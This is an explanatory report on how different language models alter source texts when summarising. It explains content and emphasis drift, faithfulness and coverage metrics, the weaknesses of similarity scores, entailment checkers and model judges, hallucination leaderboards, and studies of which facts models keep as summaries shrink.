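# How different language models change the same text when they summarise it

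## What it means for a summary to drift from its source

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write summaries of news articles, research papers, court judgments, meetings and medical notes. Two models rarely produce the same summary of the same document. One summary may include a figure that the other omits, or open with a success where the other opens with a cost overrun. Occasionally a summary contains a statement that the document doesn't support. Many of these differences are harmless, but some would mislead a reader. Part of the variation is due to chance.

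### How a model writes a summary

The program joins the document (the source) and an instruction into one text, the prompt. *Reexamining zero-shot summarization* (Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues, 2026) used a fairly typical instruction to keep to the main ideas, add nothing new and stay within a given number of words. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the summary ends. What the summary keeps from the source is a by-product of these many small choices. Some recent models write out working notes before they answer, but the basic procedure has no step for listing the facts and choosing which to keep.

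A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects which token the program picks. At zero, the program always takes the most probable token, and at higher settings it takes less probable ones more often.

A summary has to leave out most of its source. In the news collection that Bhatnagar and colleagues used, articles average about 690 words and the reference summaries about 52, or roughly thirteen words of article for every word of summary. Their medical papers average about 3,040 words and the summaries 202. It makes sense to drop the least important information first. Researchers call the importance of a piece of information its salience. How salient a model treats information as being can't be observed directly, so *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) infers it from what the model keeps as the permitted length shrinks.

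Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, call it practically impossible to specify exactly which facts a response should contain. People don't agree on them either. *References Matter* (2025) found far more variation among summaries by different people than among summaries by different models. An omission is therefore a fault only when the missing fact would have changed what the reader took away.

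### Content drift and emphasis drift

Take an invented source, a council's report on a trial of a night bus, which makes ten claims:

1. The town ran a night bus for six months.
2. It carried 140 passengers a night on average.
3. Most passengers were shift workers.
4. Nine in ten passengers rated the service good.
5. The bus ran every 40 minutes.
6. A local firm operated it.
7. The trial cost twice its budget.
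8. Passenger numbers fell in the last two months.
9. Two other towns have run similar trials.
10. The council will decide on the bus's future in March.

Summary A keeps claims 1 to 4. Summary B keeps claims 1, 2, 7 and 8 and adds that the council plans to end the service.

That last statement in B is content drift, a change in what is asserted, because the council hasn't decided anything yet. Content drift also includes altered claims, as when "most passengers were shift workers" becomes "the passengers were shift workers".

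Everything in Summary A is true to the report, so it has no content drift, but a reader would still conclude that the trial had gone well. This is emphasis drift, in which each statement may be supported but the selection, order or wording changes the emphasis. The four supported claims in Summary B shift the emphasis in the opposite direction. Emphasis drift is harder to establish than content drift because it depends on a judgement about what the source emphasised, and two careful readers may disagree about that.

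Omissions and unsupported claims can overlap. Dropping the word "most" is an omission, but it leaves a claim that the source doesn't support. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which tests ways of detecting errors in summaries of financial texts, counts lost qualifiers and over-generalisation among its ten types of hallucination, along with wrong numbers and facts attributed to the wrong company. That seems right, because what matters is whether the source still supports the claim, however the change came about.

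Researchers rarely use the word drift for changes in either content or emphasis. They usually call content drift hallucination or unfaithfulness. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, use hallucination for incorrect statements that a model introduces, more often by inventing a fact than by misattributing one. Researchers study emphasis drift under several names. Framing concerns selection or wording that favours one interpretation of the same facts, salience concerns what a summary keeps when space is short, and inclusion bias concerns who gets left out.

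Steen and Markert (2023), in *Bias in News Summarization*, distinguished two of these problems. A summariser has inclusion bias if a person's apparent group affects how likely it is to mention them, other things being equal. It has hallucination bias if one group appears more often among the people it invents. Steen and Markert varied the gender of the people in otherwise unchanged news stories and found little bias in whom the models mentioned. When gender bias occurred, it often came with a hallucination: one summary called a Melissa Levin her company's first female executive, with no basis in the article. Their models were BART, Pegasus and Llama 2 chat, all now old. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, found a different pattern when five models summarised debates in the European Parliament. The models represented speakers from left-of-centre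 parties better, and the gap came mainly from omission and much less from misreporting. A single score for "bias" would not have distinguished the two results.

Papers that use the word "drift" define it differently. *When Less is More* (2026) uses "semantic drift" for fluent, on-topic compression that distorts the source's meaning, which is a form of content drift. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses "drift" for differences among one model's repeated outputs, rather than between a summary and its source.

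### Counting claims

To put numbers on any of this, researchers split texts into atomic claims, statements small enough to check one at a time. Dejl and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that George Orwell wrote *Animal Farm* and *1984*, which makes two claims. Two ratios then do most of the work:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims in the summary that the source supports}}{\text{all claims in the summary}}$$

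$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{claims in the source that the summary keeps}}{\text{all claims in the source}}$$

In the night bus example, summary A contains four claims and the source supports all four, so its faithfulness is 4/4 = 1.0. Summary B contains five claims and the source supports four, so its faithfulness is 4/5 = 0.8. Both summaries include four of the source's ten claims, so coverage is 4/10 = 0.4 for each.

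Faithfulness does not measure what a summary leaves out. Summary A gets a perfect score even though it omits the doubled budget, and a summary consisting only of claim 6, about the local firm, would too. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) explains that this is hard to fix because an omission leaves no words in the output to check. The ratio also weighs all errors equally, so summary B would score 0.8 whether its invented claim was about the future of the service or the colour of the bus.

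Coverage measures how many claims a summary omits, but not how important they are. Summaries A and B both score 0.4, yet they would leave readers with nearly opposite impressions. One remedy is to count only the important claims. Suppose a councillor cares about claims 1, 2, 7, 8 and 10. A covers two of the five (0.4) and B covers four (0.8), so B now looks better despite its invented decision. The score also depends on which claims someone chooses to count. *OmitEHR* (2026), a method for finding omissions in summaries of hospital records, handles this by separating two judgements. The first is whether a sentence belongs in the summary, which the method estimates from past summaries written by clinicians. The second is whether the sentence's content is absent, indirectly reflected or directly stated.

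A third number, the overlap between the summaries, shows that they differ despite the tie. Together, A and B keep six of the source's claims (1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 8) but share only two, so the overlap is 2/6, or about 0.33. This doesn't measure which summary serves the reader better, and it doesn't account for B's invention. None of the three numbers measures order or tone, so they would all stay the same if the budget overrun were moved to B's first sentence or called a "blowout".

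People can check a summary against its source, but they are slow. An entailment model is a program that judges whether one text supports a given claim. To measure faithfulness, it checks the summary's claims against the source, and to measure coverage, it checks the source's claims against the summary. A model judge is a language model that scores or labels other models' summaries by following written instructions. One set of instructions, which *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reproduces, defines a consistent summary as one containing only statements that the source entails, but its evaluation steps include checking whether the summary covers the article's key points. A judge that followed both would mark summary A down for its omissions on a scale meant for support. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple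 Imperfect Metrics* (2026) reports that its judge, GPT-4o-mini, tended to reject both summaries in a pair as not informative enough, so the researchers told it to pick the more faithful one in such cases.

### Three comparisons

Faithfulness and coverage compare a summary with its source. If two different models wrote summaries A and B, comparing A with B is a separate test, because two models can make the same false claim or make entirely different claims that the source supports. A third comparison is between two summaries of the same source by one model.

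Models differ partly because their makers train them differently. After learning from a large body of text, most go through preference training, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers to steer the model towards the better kind. This can affect tone. *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) found that two methods, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and the older PPO, both made summaries more neutral in wording, DPO slightly less so. Models also have a style, meaning recurring habits of wording, sentence structure, length, order and hedging. Anthropic's *migration guide* for developers says that Claude Opus 5 writes longer answers by default than Claude Opus 4.8. Length can affect content because a longer summary has room for more claims.

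How similar two models' outputs seem depends on the baseline for comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that it had used answers to unrelated requests as the baseline, and that answers to the same request resemble each other anyway. Much of the original effect disappeared under their stricter test, though some extra similarity remained. The objection should apply more strongly to summaries, because both texts take their names, numbers and topic from the same document.

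The same model can summarise a text differently each time it runs, so a difference between two models' summaries is evidence that the models differ only if it is larger than the difference between runs of one model. Bhatnagar and colleagues generated 100 summaries of each document with the same prompt and settings. For one news article, a small Llama model's summaries scored from 0.41 to 0.71 on BERTScore, which measures how close a summary is in meaning to one written by a person.

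Their figures for another article show how this affects comparisons between models. Gemma 3 averaged 0.645 on BERTScore and Qwen 2.5 averaged 0.629, a gap of 0.016. The standard deviation among Qwen's own summaries was 0.035, more than twice the gap. If the scores followed a bell curve (they didn't quite), a single Qwen summary would beat a single Gemma summary about a third of the time. Ranking the models from one run each is therefore close to guesswork, though a hundred runs each make the ranking reasonably secure for that article. On AlignScore, which estimates how well the source supports the summary, Gemma averaged 0.48 and Llama 3.2 averaged 0.12, a gap wider than the standard deviation within either model. But Gemma's hundred summaries of that article covered almost the whole scale from 0 to 1, so someone who reads only one of them can't rely much on the average.

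These models had three or four billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones of 2026. The evidence for newer and larger models comes from related tasks. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for uses of a plastic bottle. They ran ten wordings of the request 100 times each on every model. The choice of model accounted for 41% of the variation in the ideas' originality, and repeat runs for 11%. For the number of ideas, the shares were 51% and 34%, so the role of chance depends heavily on the measure. Summaries of the same document probably vary less than ideas for using a bottle, but they still vary. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience*, five runs of the same model at a low temperature scored roughly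 0.75 to 0.80 for agreement on which claims to include, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Any agreement score between two different models has to be compared with that range.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the problem. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports sending a Qwen3 model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". They differed because the server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. That changes the rounding errors, occasionally by enough to change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. With software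 that kept the order constant, all 1,000 texts were identical. Ordinary users seldom have that option, and on some models they can't lower the temperature either. Anthropic rejects any request to Claude Opus 4.7 or Opus 5 that changes it from the default.

The practical remedy is to run each model several times and attribute to the models only differences larger than those between runs. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a test of how well models back up clinical answers with verbatim quotations, repeated its whole procedure three times. On one of its scores, GPT-5.4 led Gemini 3.8 Flash by 2 points in the first round, 12 in the second and 9 in the third. One round would have been enough to separate Claude Opus 5 from the other two, since it scored between 37 and 43 on the same measure while they never fell below 69.

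## Whether automatic scores can tell a change of style from a change of fact

Repeated runs can show that two models' summaries differ by more than chance, but not whether they differ in wording or in facts. To tell which, researchers mostly use programs that score text. A test from November 2026 gives reason to distrust one very common kind of score.

### Similarity scores

Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, tested a text embedding model, a program that turns a passage into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that passages with similar content get similar lists. The list can be pictured as a direction in a space with many dimensions, 320 in this case. The usual way to compare two passages is to take the cosine of the angle between their directions:

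$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{A\cdot B}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}$$

Two lists that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. The calculation takes very little computing power, so it is tempting to use it to compare thousands of summaries.

Each triplet in Adeola's benchmark, FOF-Bench, contains an original passage, such as part of a Wikipedia article, a scientific abstract or a very short story, and two new versions written by a language model, Mistral Small. One version keeps every fact but changes the style, while the other copies nearly all the wording and alters one fact, such as a name, a number, a quantifier or which of two events caused the other. In one triplet, the original describes charged particles moving outside a magnesium surface. The altered copy replaces magnesium with beryllium, and the style rewrite keeps the magnesium but adds phrases like "in this highly detailed scientific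 work".

A score that tracked facts would rate a faithful rewrite as closer to the original than a copy with an altered fact. On 8,327 triplets that Adeola had set aside for testing, the embedding model rated the altered copy as closer in 99.58% of cases. It got about 35 right, while guessing at random would have got about half right. The average similarity to the original was 0.99 for the altered copies and 0.83 for the faithful rewrites. If that carries over to summaries, two models' summaries that report the same facts in different styles could score as less similar than two summaries that disagree about a key figure.

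The rewrites averaged 574 words and the originals 116, which made the test harder for the model. Length clearly mattered, since the altered copy's average lead was 0.12 for the quarter of rewrites that had grown least and 0.22 for the quarter that had grown most. But many rewrites in the first group were still two or three times as long as the original, so the test doesn't show how large the lead would be between texts of equal length, as summaries written to a word limit usually are. About one rewrite in six was also too long for the embedding model, which cut off the end before scoring it. Nobody checked by hand that the rewrites had kept the facts. Adeola tested only one small model, with 80 million parameters. The direction of the result probably holds more widely, but the 99.58% figure may not.

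Adeola then retrained the model on 66,610 other triplets, rewarding it for placing the rewrite closer than the altered copy. Correct rankings rose from 0.42% to 29.37%, which is still worse than chance. After retraining, the rewrites scored higher on average than the altered copies (0.982 against 0.950), even though most rankings were wrong, because the model was right by wide margins in a minority of triplets and wrong by narrower margins in the rest.

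Retraining also made the model worse at judging summaries. It had learned to treat two texts as equivalent only if they contain the same facts, and a summary never contains all the facts in its source. Adeola ran the model on 1,600 news summaries that experts had rated for consistency with the article. The correlation between its similarity scores and the experts' ratings was already weak at 0.21, and retraining reduced it to 0.02. One summary of a football story got full marks from the experts, but after retraining its similarity to the article dropped from 0.91 to 0.45 because it left out other details. Another summary, which attached invented claims to the names of real players, got 2 out of 5 from the experts, but its similarity rose from 0.41 to 0.89. High scores had become uninformative in general. On a standard set of sentence pairs, the average similarity of two sentences that contradict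 each other rose from 0.30 to 0.80.

Older scores that count shared words have the same weakness, and it is easier to see. ROUGE, the best known, measures how many of a reference text's words or short phrases appear in the text under test. The night bus report contains the claim that "the trial cost twice its budget". The false version "the trial cost half its budget" shares five of its six words, while the true version "the scheme went 100% over what the council had set aside" shares only "the". Malin and colleagues found that many researchers consider such scores inadequate for judging factual correctness, though they remain popular. BERTScore, which compares embeddings of individual tokens, handles synonyms better, but it can still rate two texts on the same subject as similar when they state different facts. The differences in BERTScore that Bhatnagar and colleagues measured between Gemma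 and Qwen may therefore reflect wording as much as content.

Part of the trouble is that similarity measures such as cosine give the same result whichever text comes first, while support runs in one direction. A source should support everything in its summary, but the summary can leave out some of what the source says.

### Checking one claim at a time

Entailment models test for support in one direction only. Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026), in *SAUCE*, used one to score summaries of telephone calls of about ten minutes each, in English translation. To measure faithfulness, their method goes through these steps:

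1. GPT-4o splits the summary into atomic claims.
2. The program cuts the transcript of the call into chunks of five lines.
3. An entailment model called DeBERTa-v3 gives every pairing of a claim with a chunk a score between 0 and 1.
4. A claim counts as supported if at least one chunk scores above 0.9.

Coverage is the reverse check, of whether the important facts in the call appear in the summary. GPT-4o picks the 20 most important facts in the call, and does this five times because its choice varies from run to run. The entailment model then checks every fact on the combined list against each line of the summary. A fact that GPT-4o picks in all five runs counts five times, which is a crude but sensible way of giving important facts more weight. The coverage score therefore depends on which facts GPT-4o picks as important.

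Rewording alone shouldn't lower either score, since a claim can be supported in any words. The method also lists the claims that failed, so a reader can look them up in the transcript, which isn't possible with only a cosine similarity of 0.83.

Sung and colleagues used SAUCE to compare 200-word summaries by four models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and Mistral-7B. GPT-4o had the highest faithfulness and DeepSeek-R1 the lowest, below even the smaller model trained to imitate it. But DeepSeek-R1 had the highest coverage, and GPT-4o scored below Mistral-7B, a much smaller model. GPT-4o's low coverage is more convincing because GPT-4o wrote the list of important facts. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and Sung and colleagues tested nothing newer.

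GPT-4o tends to replace particulars with general terms. This is a matter of style, but it appears to protect the model's faithfulness score, because a general statement is harder to get wrong. In one call, a speaker describes a boy called Ashraf who is learning baseball, karate and basketball at summer school. GPT-4o wrote that Ashraf was "learning various sports", which is true but vague. Mistral-7B listed the sports but called the boy Ahmad. The same call covered a green card application whose first step had been approved. GPT-4o mentioned a discussion about securing a green card, while DeepSeek-R1 reported the approval but added a reason for it that nobody in the call had given.

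A further experiment shows that summaries can become much vaguer with little effect on the faithfulness score. Sung and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise error-filled machine transcripts and translations, then checked the summaries against the accurate versions. For the Arabic calls, faithfulness fell only from 0.98 to 0.95, while coverage fell from 0.28 to 0.17. The summaries had mostly switched to general statements that were unlikely to be wrong. Some claims were still false. In one Spanish call, a man received no help during a visit, but the summary said he showed a lack of interest.

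The entailment model also makes mistakes. Sung and colleagues tested it on a public collection of statements about telephone conversations that people had already marked as supported or unsupported. With whole conversations and the 0.9 threshold, it accepted 92% of the supported statements but also 60% of the unsupported ones. Many of the errors were about who did what. For example, when speaker A said that "he" plays on the television series *Murphy Brown*, the model accepted the claim that A plays on it. With a threshold of 0.98, the model would have accepted 85% of the supported statements and 39% of the unsupported ones. Sung and colleagues kept 0.9 because they thought it was more important to recognise supported statements than to reject unsupported ones.

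Errors on that scale would make the differences between models look smaller. If the same rates applied to summaries, one with every claim supported would score 0.92 and one with only 80% of its claims supported would score 0.86, so a real gap of 20 points would appear as 6. The rates can't carry over exactly, since GPT-4o's summaries of the Arabic calls scored 0.98, which is higher than 0.92. The public collection is also an unreliable standard, because its annotators agreed unanimously on only about half of the statements. Still, a small gap between two models' scores could reflect a larger gap in how many of their claims are supported.

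SAUCE does at least detect when a model's output collapses, which not every automatic score does. Sung and colleagues damaged a copy of Mistral-7B until it produced strings of word fragments in several alphabets. On the Spanish calls, SummaC, an older score that also relies on entailment, gave this gibberish 0.60 and normal summaries 0.64. On SAUCE, faithfulness fell from 0.94 to 0.36 and coverage from 0.36 to zero.

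SAUCE's agreement with people is less impressive. Twelve participants ranked summaries by the four models for accuracy and informativeness, which yielded 132 pairs. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, SAUCE's coverage score matched the informativeness rankings at 0.48, and its faithfulness score matched the accuracy rankings at 0.26. Sung and colleagues describe this as alignment with human judgement, which is generous for faithfulness, since SummaC did almost as well, at 0.23. However, the participants agreed with one another on only 60% of pairs, so no score could have matched them all closely.

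### Judges that favour their own style

A model judge can do the whole check itself. It reads the source and the summary together, so it can find support spread over distant passages, which a checker limited to five lines at a time will miss. Malin and colleagues concluded that model judges are commonly the measure that agrees best with people's judgements of faithfulness.

A model judge's single verdict is hard to trace, and it may rest on something other than the facts. Sung and colleagues report testing FineSurE, which relies on a model judge, by having it compare summaries with key facts extracted from those same summaries. The faithfulness score should have been 1, but it averaged between 0.90 and 0.92, depending on the language. They also cite research showing that judges favour longer summaries and can overlook factual contradictions when the prose is fluent.

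The bias that matters most for comparing models is self-preference, a judge model's tendency to favour text like its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models acting as evaluators recognise and favour their own text. In 2026 Fang and colleagues described a wider bias towards machine-written summaries over human ones. If a GPT model scores a GPT summary against a Claude summary, part of the gap in scores may come from familiar phrasing and sentence structure, even when the judge is told to assess only the facts.

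The simplest precaution is to ignore a judge's verdict on its own work, as a 2026 comparison of five models does. This may not be enough, because a model trained on another model's outputs is likely to pick up some of its style, and the judge could then favour that model too. Using several judges from different makers makes the result depend less on any one of them, and one study of framing gets its ratings from a calibrated jury of models.

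### Published rates of unsupported statements

Two public leaderboards use automatic scores to rank models by how well they stick to a fixed set of sources. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, runs the one closest to ordinary summarising. The version launched in November 2025 has just over 7,700 articles on subjects from sport to law, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara tells every model to summarise using only the passage, draw no inferences, keep the passage's tone and stay under a fifth of its length. Its own detection program, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The articles are secret, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on them.

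*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the other, which Google built. One of its four parts, FACTS Grounding, tests whether a model's long answers stay within a document it has been given. Model judges score the answers. Google DeepMind (2025) put Kaggle, a Google subsidiary that hosts data science competitions, in charge of testing the models and of the private half of the questions. The table shows some results from both launches.

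| Model | Vectara's test: summaries counted as hallucinated (lower is better) | FACTS Grounding: accuracy, with 95% interval (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 74.2% ± 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | over 10% | 69.6% ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | 69.0% ± 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | 61.8% ± 2.3 |
| Grok 4 | over 10% | 54.7% ± 2.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | – | 50.0% ± 2.3 |

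The most capable models didn't do best. A small, cheap Gemini model led Vectara's test, while Gemini 3 Pro didn't make the top 25. On FACTS Grounding, Gemini 3 Pro scored below its predecessor by more than the margin of error, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 ranked first with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Scores vary so much between successive versions that a result for "GPT" or "Gemini" in general means little. These figures predate the leading models of late 2026.

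The two columns measure different things, so subtracting one from 100 won't give the other. Vectara's rate also differs from the share of unsupported claims, because HHEM gives one verdict on the whole summary and longer summaries have more chances to fail. Suppose 1% of a model's claims are unsupported and the detector catches every one. About 10% of its summaries would fail if each made ten claims, and about 18% if each made twenty, even though the error rate per claim is the same. Vectara publishes average summary lengths, which are worth reading next to the rates. It leaves refusals out of the rate and reports them separately, since a model could otherwise rank higher by declining the difficult articles.

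Vectara sells HHEM, the detector it uses to rank models. Its own researchers write in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) that trained detectors and model judges both still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means having a model answer from documents that a search has found.) Mistakes matter most near the top of the table. If a detector caught 80% of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flagged 2% of faithful ones, a model that was unfaithful 2% of the time would get a published rate of 3.6%, and more than half of its flagged summaries would be faithful. If loose paraphrase set off more false alarms than near-verbatim copying, the ranking would partly reflect differences in style.

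The larger gap in these scores is that they don't measure omission. Vectara doesn't check which facts a summary keeps, so a model could score well by writing a few safe sentences. Emphasis isn't measured either. The instructions tell models to keep the passage's tone, but no score measures whether they do. The published results for FACTS Grounding give one accuracy figure per model, with no separate count of omissions.

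Another part of the FACTS suite, which asks questions about images, shows what such a count can add. People have written a list of essential facts for each question, and Cheng and colleagues report separately how often a model's answers covered those facts and how often they contained no contradiction. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the facts more often than GPT-5 (67.7% against 59.9%) but avoided contradictions less often (58.8% against 64.7%). Their combined scores, which require both, were less than three points apart.

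## Which facts models keep when the summary gets shorter

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) examines omissions, which the leaderboards don't measure. Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues compared 13 models by reducing the permitted summary length in steps and recording which facts each model kept.

### Measuring what survives

The study used 200 clinical trial abstracts, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers (where researchers discuss earlier work), 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers and 90 meeting transcripts. The abstracts averaged 290 words and the transcripts almost 11,000. Ready-made summaries of such texts are rare in training data, so the models were less likely to have learned a standard way of summarising them. The study tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, seven versions of Llama, two of OLMo, Mistral 7B and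 Mixtral, all from 2023 or 2024.

The method has five steps:

1. Each model summarises a document in up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, five times at each length.
2. GPT-4o reads a sample of the summaries and writes questions that they answer, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?" The questions have to suit most documents of the same kind.
3. A program groups the questions that ask for the same thing, and the researchers merge overlapping groups by hand. They ended up with 21 questions for trials and 10 for meetings.
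4. A small Llama model answers each question from the full document and splits the answer into atomic claims.
5. An entailment model called MiniCheck decides whether a summary supports each claim.

A question's score is the share of the claims in its full answer that the summary supports:

$$f(t,s)=\frac{1}{|A_t|}\sum_{a\in A_t}e(a,s)$$

Here $t$ is the question, $s$ is the summary and $A_t$ is the set of claims in the full answer. The term $e(a,s)$ is 1 if the summary supports claim $a$ and 0 if it doesn't.

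Suppose a model writes these three summaries of the night bus report:

- **10 words:** A town's six-month night bus trial cost twice its budget.
- **20 words:** A town's six-month night bus trial averaged 140 passengers nightly but cost twice its budget. The council decides in March.
- **50 words:** A town's six-month night bus trial, which a local firm ran, averaged 140 passengers a night, mostly shift workers, but numbers fell in the last two months. The trial cost twice its budget. Two other towns have run similar trials, and the council will decide the service's future in March.

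| Question | Claims in the full answer | 10 words | 20 words | 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How did the service run? | 1, 5, 6 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Who used it, and how much? | 2, 3, 8 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| What did it cost? | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What happens next? | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Have other towns tried it? | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.93 |

The cost counts as highly salient because it still appears at ten words. However, the method may miss facts that every model leaves out. None of the three summaries, for example, mentions that nine in ten passengers rated the service good. GPT-4o writes its questions from summaries, so such a fact would probably never get a question, and leaving it out wouldn't lower any model's score.

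In the trial summaries, the subject of the study and the condition being treated scored high even in ten-word summaries. The study design and statistical significance mostly appeared only in summaries of 100 words or more. The summaries covered adverse effects fairly consistently when the abstract mentioned them, even though only 26% of the abstracts did.

Some models covered more than others in summaries of about the same length. At 200 words, GPT-4o averaged 0.81 for coverage on the trial abstracts and Llama 3.1 averaged 0.71. Both left out a good deal, given that 200 words is more than two thirds the length of the average abstract. GPT-4o's lead is a little surprising because it covered less than the much smaller Mistral-7B when Sung and colleagues tested them on telephone calls. The two studies measure coverage differently, but a model that covers one kind of text well may not do so with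 another.

### Whether two models keep the same facts

To compare two models' summaries claim by claim, Trienes and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Suppose a document yields 100 claims and two summaries keep 30 each. If both had picked at random, they would disagree on about 42 claims. If they share 25 claims and each has five that the other lacks, they disagree on 10, and alpha is 1 − 10/42, or about 0.76.

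That is roughly the level of agreement between repeated runs of one model, which is about 0.80 for the trial abstracts and 0.75 for the other texts. In the example, an alpha of 0.76 means that one claim in six changes when the same model writes the summary again. This agreement fell slightly as summaries got longer, probably because documents contain many facts of middling importance that a model might include in one run and omit in the next.

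Models from the same family didn't consistently agree more with one another than with models from other families, though some did, including the Llama 3.1 models on trial abstracts. Newer and larger models tended to agree more with GPT-4o-mini, regardless of which company made them. On this evidence, switching to another company's model may not change which facts a summary keeps any more than switching between two models from the same company.

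A later study, *What Matters to an LLM?* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found clearer similarities between models from the same family. Seven models (two Llamas, four from the Qwen2.5 family and DeepSeek-V3.1) summarised 3,000 news articles and 819 chat conversations at ten lengths, from 10 to 100 words. The study measured a word's importance as the share of a model's ten summaries of a text that contained it. The resulting word rankings were more alike among models from the same family than among models of similar size, especially for news.

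The two results may be compatible, because one study counted claims and the other counted words. If the Qwen models wrote "physician" where the Llama models wrote "doctor", a word count would show a difference between the families even though the fact was the same. The four Qwen models also all came from one generation, while the Llama models in the earlier study spanned three.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a small program to predict each word's importance from a model's internal activity as it processed the document. The predictions were best in the middle and later layers, and clearly worse when the researchers replaced the model's learned settings with random ones. The model's internal activity therefore seems to contain something like a ranking of the facts, although no separate step ranks them. However, names of people and places were among the most important words, so the program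 may partly have learned that names usually matter.

### How much of the pattern comes from the source

Trienes and colleagues conclude that models apply a highly consistent notion of salience. One piece of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They averaged each question's score over all the documents and checked whether the questions ranked in the same order from run to run. The correlation averaged 0.98, but a baseline that filled its summaries with random text from the source scored 0.92.

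Randomly selected text isn't chosen for importance, so most of that stability must come from the documents and the averaging. If the answer to one question recurs throughout a typical document and the answer to another takes up half a sentence, random text will nearly always score higher on the first. Alpha is better evidence because it subtracts the agreement expected by chance. A random selection should have an alpha near zero, far below the models' 0.75 to 0.80.

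The facts that models keep consistently aren't necessarily the ones a reader would want. Eighteen experts rated how important each question was for a summary, on a scale from 1 to 5. Three physicians rated the questions about trials, and five people with relevant training rated each of the other sets. The table shows how closely the experts agreed with one another, and how closely their ratings matched what the summaries kept.

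| Kind of text | Experts with one another | Random text with experts | Models' summaries with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.51 to 0.59 |
| Clinical trials | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.24 to 0.34 |
| Related-work sections | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.23 to 0.26 |
| Astrophysics discussions | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.25 to 0.31 |

The last column covers only the models with individual results, four for meetings and six for the other texts. The published averages seem too low to match these results. Across all four kinds of text, the published average for the models is 0.24, barely above the 0.22 for random text, yet all six models scored between 0.25 and 0.35. For meetings, the published average is 0.31, yet four of the few models that could read such long transcripts scored above 0.5. The averages may include the simple baselines as well as the models.

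The separate figures are more informative. For meetings, the models matched the experts about as well as the experts matched one another, and far better than random text did. For trials and related-work sections, the models did only about as well as random text. The trial result is more worrying than the related-work result, because the physicians agreed with one another reasonably well and the models still missed what the physicians wanted. All these figures are rough. With only ten questions about meetings, for example, a correlation of 0.55 would occur by chance about one time in ten.

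This table shows the mismatch in individual questions that the researchers picked as examples. Scores run from 1 to 5.

| Question | Weight in models' summaries | Models' own rating | Experts' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials: What significant statistical results are reported? | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Trials: How did the intervention and control groups compare? | 3.2 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Trials: What is the main outcome? | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
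| Trials: What implications or recommendations does the study suggest? | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Astrophysics: What broader context does the study address? | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Astrophysics: How do the findings relate to existing theories? | 1.6 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

The summaries gave more weight to a trial's implications than to its statistical results, while the physicians wanted the reverse. One physician thought readers should work out the implications themselves. A summary that puts implications first could give a doctor the recommendation but not the numbers behind it, which is emphasis drift by the physicians' standard.

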